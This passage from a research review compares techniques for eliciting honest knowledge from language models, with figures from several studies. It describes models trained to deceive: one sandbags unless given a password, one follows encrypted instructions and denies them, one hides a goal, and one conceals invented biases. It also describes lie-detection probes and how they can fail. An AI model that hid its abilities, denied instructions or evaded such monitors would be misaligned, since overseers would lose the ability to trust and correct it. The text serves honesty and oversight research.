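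Suppose there are four claims, and the labels follow a concept the model has, such as mathematical correctness. The model might then give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three (the probabilities here are invented), for a score of 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. Labels without a pattern would get 0.5 each, for a lower score of −2.77. If every claim were labelled "true", the labels would be even easier to predict, so Wen and colleagues add simple logical rules. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct.

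Labels that match popular belief can also be predictable and obey these rules, so in principle ICM has the same weakness as CCS. Only experiments can show which concept it finds. The table gives accuracy in per cent for pretrained Llama 3 models.

| Task | Trained on given labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
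| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The given labels are correct ones, except in the third row, where each comes from a single human rater.

TruthfulQA is the most useful test here because popular belief is often wrong on its questions. ICM's labels were apparently closer to what an informed person would accept than to popular belief. Wen and colleagues also prompted the models with examples whose labels were as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random. This worked less well than prompting with ICM's labels, which they suspect fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

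People can't judge the blog task well. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time. Even if all of ICM's errors fell on pairs that people also got wrong, it would still have been right on half of those pairs, so it can't simply have been predicting the annotators' answers. But many bloggers mention their own gender, so a model can learn from ordinary text which writing styles go with which gender. It can't learn the answers about a theft that everyone has missed in this way, because nobody has written them down.

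ICM did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, because that preference is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poems. ICM can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it gives researchers no way to specify which concept they want.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but the labels covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as honesty.

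### When another property stands out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests are too easy. In those tests, truth is often the most prominent property, correct and incorrect examples are equally common, and the model could answer every question. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these advantages and tried several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute.

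Canavan and colleagues tested both methods without labels and *easy-to-hard* methods. For example, they trained one probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to maths problems. For each problem, they randomly chose one of two solutions and added a distracting feature to it, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the solution. The methods did worse when this feature was prominent.

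Another experiment used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about correctness.

In another test, they trained the methods on sets of command sequences, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then asked them to identify malicious ones. They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no true-or-false answer, to see whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors trained without labels, or combining unlabelled methods with labels for easy examples, only partly helped.

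The results on TruthfulQA may therefore depend on truth being the most prominent property there. In the vault, "this footage would convince a person" could easily be more prominent than "the diamond is there".

### Training a model to confess

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares a wide range of methods on five cases of dishonesty in Anthropic's Claude models. Two cases use an ordinary Claude model. In one, it lies because its role calls for it, and in the other, it gives wrong answers when the user seems to want the information for a harmful purpose. The other three cases use models trained to behave dishonestly. One hides its mathematical ability unless the prompt contains a password, one follows encrypted instructions, and one pursues a hidden goal. The last two also deny what they are doing.

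The methods could not use labels or examples from these cases. The best ones trained the model on general examples of honesty. In one example, the prompt tells the model to act as a car mechanic who plays down serious faults, and the model admits this when the user asks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote both the roughly 10,000 deceptive prompts and the honest replies, so nobody had to label them by hand.

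This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and also prompting the model to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come only from disrupting the model's earlier training in dishonesty.

The encrypted instructions come closest of these cases to a question the overseer can't check. The model had denied knowing of any hidden instruction, but after honesty training and prompting it correctly decoded "mkxtm xtva fhfxgm ebdx abza wktft" as "treat each moment like high drama". Honesty rates here reached about 80%. The honesty examples didn't contain the cipher, so the decoded text must have come from what the model already knew.

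Results were weaker on the hidden goal, where honesty training reached 36% and prompting alone 10%. Wang and colleagues weren't sure how well that model understood its own goal. In all five cases, the false answers come from instructions, suspicion of the user or deliberate training, so none of them tests a model that repeats a labeller's honest mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Asking a model whether a transcript of its own answers contained falsehoods gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version trained to be honest gave 0.88. Truth probes did poorly. A probe trained on replies to instructions to be honest or dishonest reached only 0.70 on role-play in Claude Haiku 3.5, although another team had reported 0.96 for a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token raised the best probe result to 0.82.

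In one case, researchers did find an excellent internal readout, a single feature of Claude Haiku 3.5 that marks the correct multiple-choice answer. It identified every wrong answer that the model gave to users with apparently harmful intentions, as the coexistence claim would predict. But the feature is specific to multiple-choice questions, and a researcher has to know to read it.

### A reviewer that developers can switch on

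*Split Personality Training* adds a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, that developers can switch on and off. The model first answers with the adapter off. The developer then switches it on and adds a phrase prompting the model to review its answer honestly. Because the adapter is off while the model answers, training the adapter can't change those answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used for training. For each task, it saw one answer given under a neutral prompt and one under a prompt designed to encourage misbehaviour, and it knew which was which. Someone who saw only the answer wouldn't have this information, so a reviewer that predicted what that person would write would not always match the label. The reviewer being trained could still learn to predict what a better-informed Claude would write.

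The main test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that had been trained with invented biases, such as mentioning a country's population for no reason, and had learned to deny them. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to them, so it scored 50% on a balanced set of answers. With the adapter, it scored 96.0%. An ordinary Llama that reviewed the same answers scored 72.2%, so some of the misbehaviour was visible in the text.

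The ordinary Llama hadn't practised writing reviews, which may explain part of its lower score. But the trained reviewer also named the invented biases, which weren't in its review training, and this is much better evidence of hidden knowledge than the score alone.

A version never trained on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) or related topics also scored 96.0%. In a separate test on Qwen3 14B, the reviewer reached 90.6% on new topics and a linear probe 81.0%. But the reviewer was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless it had trained on them. The paper's explanation is that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the reviewer has no knowledge to report.

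### Telling a model who is grading it

Evaluation-conditioned training, the method of Harris and colleagues, adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. When the trained model is used, the description is of a better evaluator than any in the training data. The hope is that a model that has learned how evaluators differ will work out what an ideal evaluator would want.

In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed, which the prompt described. When the prompt then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

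The method worked in only six of nine training runs. The training rewards helped it, because over the lower half of the range the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it. A labeller who never notices mistakes would provide no examples where rejecting a wrong answer earns more.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant. When asked for an unbiased article, the trained model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

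To elicit latent knowledge, the description would have to name an evaluator nobody can fool. A model could respond by reporting what it knows or by predicting the judgement of an unusually careful person. Testing the model on one-digit sums can't show which it is doing.

### Decoders that describe activations in words

A linear probe answers only one question, so researchers need new labels for each additional question. LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026) instead train a language model as a decoder that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. This decoder closely resembles the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined attaching to the vault's predictor.

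Like that reporter, a decoder may learn to simulate a person instead of reading what the model knows. It also has knowledge of its own, so even if it correctly describes an activation as being about a stolen diamond, it may have guessed the theft from related clues rather than read it there.

One check would be to test the decoder on activations from a model that has seen the same text but doesn't know the fact. If the decoder still answers correctly, the answer didn't come from hidden knowledge in the activations. *Split Personality Training* has the model review itself instead of using a separate decoder, but its adapter is also a trained reporter.

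### How many labels a truth probe needs

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probes improve with more labels and larger models. Their truth data pairs true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", with false versions that change only the last part. They tested each probe on kinds of fact that were not in its training data. They reported error as 1 minus the AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

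Two formulas fit the results for the Qwen 2.5 models and a probe that reads every layer. N is the number of parameters in billions and D is the number of labels.

floor = 0.15 × N^−0.22

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The floor is the error that remains no matter how many labels the researcher adds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formulas give an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the figures are 0.82, 0.92 and 0.94. The measured errors typically differ from the formulas' predictions by about 0.03. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token does better than the larger probe with few labels but worse with many.

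On these facts, a good probe often needs far more than the fifty labels that were enough in easier tests. Some of the remaining error probably comes from missing knowledge, since a small model may never have learned where Bruce Darnell served. Larger models need fewer labels, which gives some support to the claim that an honest reporter can be obtained with little labeled data.

But the labels come from a public database, so they match an informed person's answers. The formulas don't predict whether a probe will track the truth or that person's answer when the two differ.

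### The costs side by side

| Method | What researchers add | Data and labels | Do the labels separate truth from the expected answer? | Main result | Tested beyond the training cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Fine-tuning | Labels from a weaker model | No, they include its mistakes | Corrects some of the teacher's errors | On questions the teacher gets wrong |
| ICM (Wen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 2,000 to 2,600 unlabelled examples per main task, and a logical rule | No labels given | 90.9% on TruthfulQA | New questions of the same kind |
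| Honesty training and prompts (Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and a prompt | Honest replies to deceptive prompts | From what the prompt demands, but not from human mistakes | Honest answers rise from 27% to 65% | Yes, five cases without labels |
| *Split Personality Training* | A switchable adapter | About 2,000 to 3,000 written reviews for the 70B model | Partly, because the labeller has extra information | 96.0% on hidden biases | Yes, but poor on fabricated statistics |
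| Evaluation-conditioned training (Harris and colleagues) | An adapter and a description of the evaluator | Rewards for judging one-digit sums | Yes, in part of the training | Wrong answers accepted fall from 47.9% to 21.6% | A stricter evaluator, but the same kind of sum |
| Truth probe (Wu and Wei) | A small classifier | 32 to 1 million labelled statements | No | AUROC of 0.94 for the largest model | New kinds of fact |

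The additions require few resources compared with training a language model. The difficulty, shown in the fourth column, is that none of these methods uses labels that separate the truth from mistakes people make sincerely and can't detect.

### Did training find a reporter or build one?

Honest answers after training might come from a reporter that already existed or from one that the training built. An existing reporter might work on questions unlike the training examples, because it developed for use in the network's own computation, while a new one may work only on questions similar to those examples.

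Some of the knowledge was clearly there beforehand, since the honesty examples couldn't have supplied the decoded instruction, nor the review examples the invented biases. But these cases don't show that the readout was there too, because a network can contain the knowledge without it, as the bit counts for Christiano's two heads illustrated.

If a readout already exists, a few labels should be enough to find it. Wu and Wei's probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor on the smallest Qwen model, but only 240 on the largest, so the larger network must be supplying most of what the probe needs. This argument is weaker for honesty training and *Split Personality Training*, because a written confession or review carries much more information than a yes-or-no label, and thousands of them could teach a model a lot.

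Counting labels also understates the supervision behind ICM. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of methods like ICM, calls the whole process semi-supervised because the search starts from a pretrained model. That model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many correct judgements about what is true.

If the same method worked on a network with random weights, its success would come from the method rather than from what the network had learned. Wu and Wei ran a related comparison on OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies from different points in its training. With a million labels each time, the error of a probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the finished base model. Since the number of labels stayed the same, the improvement came from the network.

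Two of their other results agree with this. On the Qwen models, probes on the first layer stayed near chance even with 100,000 labels, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference. But Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. An early copy of a model also knows fewer facts, so the comparison doesn't show whether later training added a readout or just more knowledge. A better comparison would use only facts that both copies can state correctly when asked.

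Reading a network without changing its weights gives training less opportunity to build an honest reporter that wasn't already there. In one version of *Split Personality Training*, the adapter switches on only after the answer, so the reviewer reads the activations that the original model produced while answering. Accuracy was 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, compared with 96.0% when the adapter could reprocess the whole conversation. Most of the performance therefore didn't require changing how the model processed the answer. But the adapter still changes the computation during the review, where it might learn to translate those activations into honest answers.

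Prompting changes no weights. Wang and colleagues found that when they took four answers to an honesty prompt, at least one was honest more often than a single answer from the honesty-trained model was, in every case except the encrypted instructions. If each answer about the hidden goal had an independent 10% chance of being honest, four answers would include an honest one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), close to the 36% for honesty training. The finding suggests that training often made an existing kind of answer more common instead of creating a new one. Someone would still have to work out which of the four answers was honest.

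*Split Personality Training* also tries to measure how much a reviewer relies on knowledge of its own reasoning. The researchers swapped the system prompts, so that each answer followed instructions that hadn't produced it. This reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model reviewing its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on answers from Qwen. Gemma has no access to Qwen's reasoning, so the paper attributes those 4.5 points to clues in the text, and the remaining 4.7 of the 9.2 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. The estimate is rough, because Qwen's answers may contain more or fewer clues than Gemma's.

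All of these comparisons describe a model at one moment, and a readout that works then may become unreliable once the model is trained against it.
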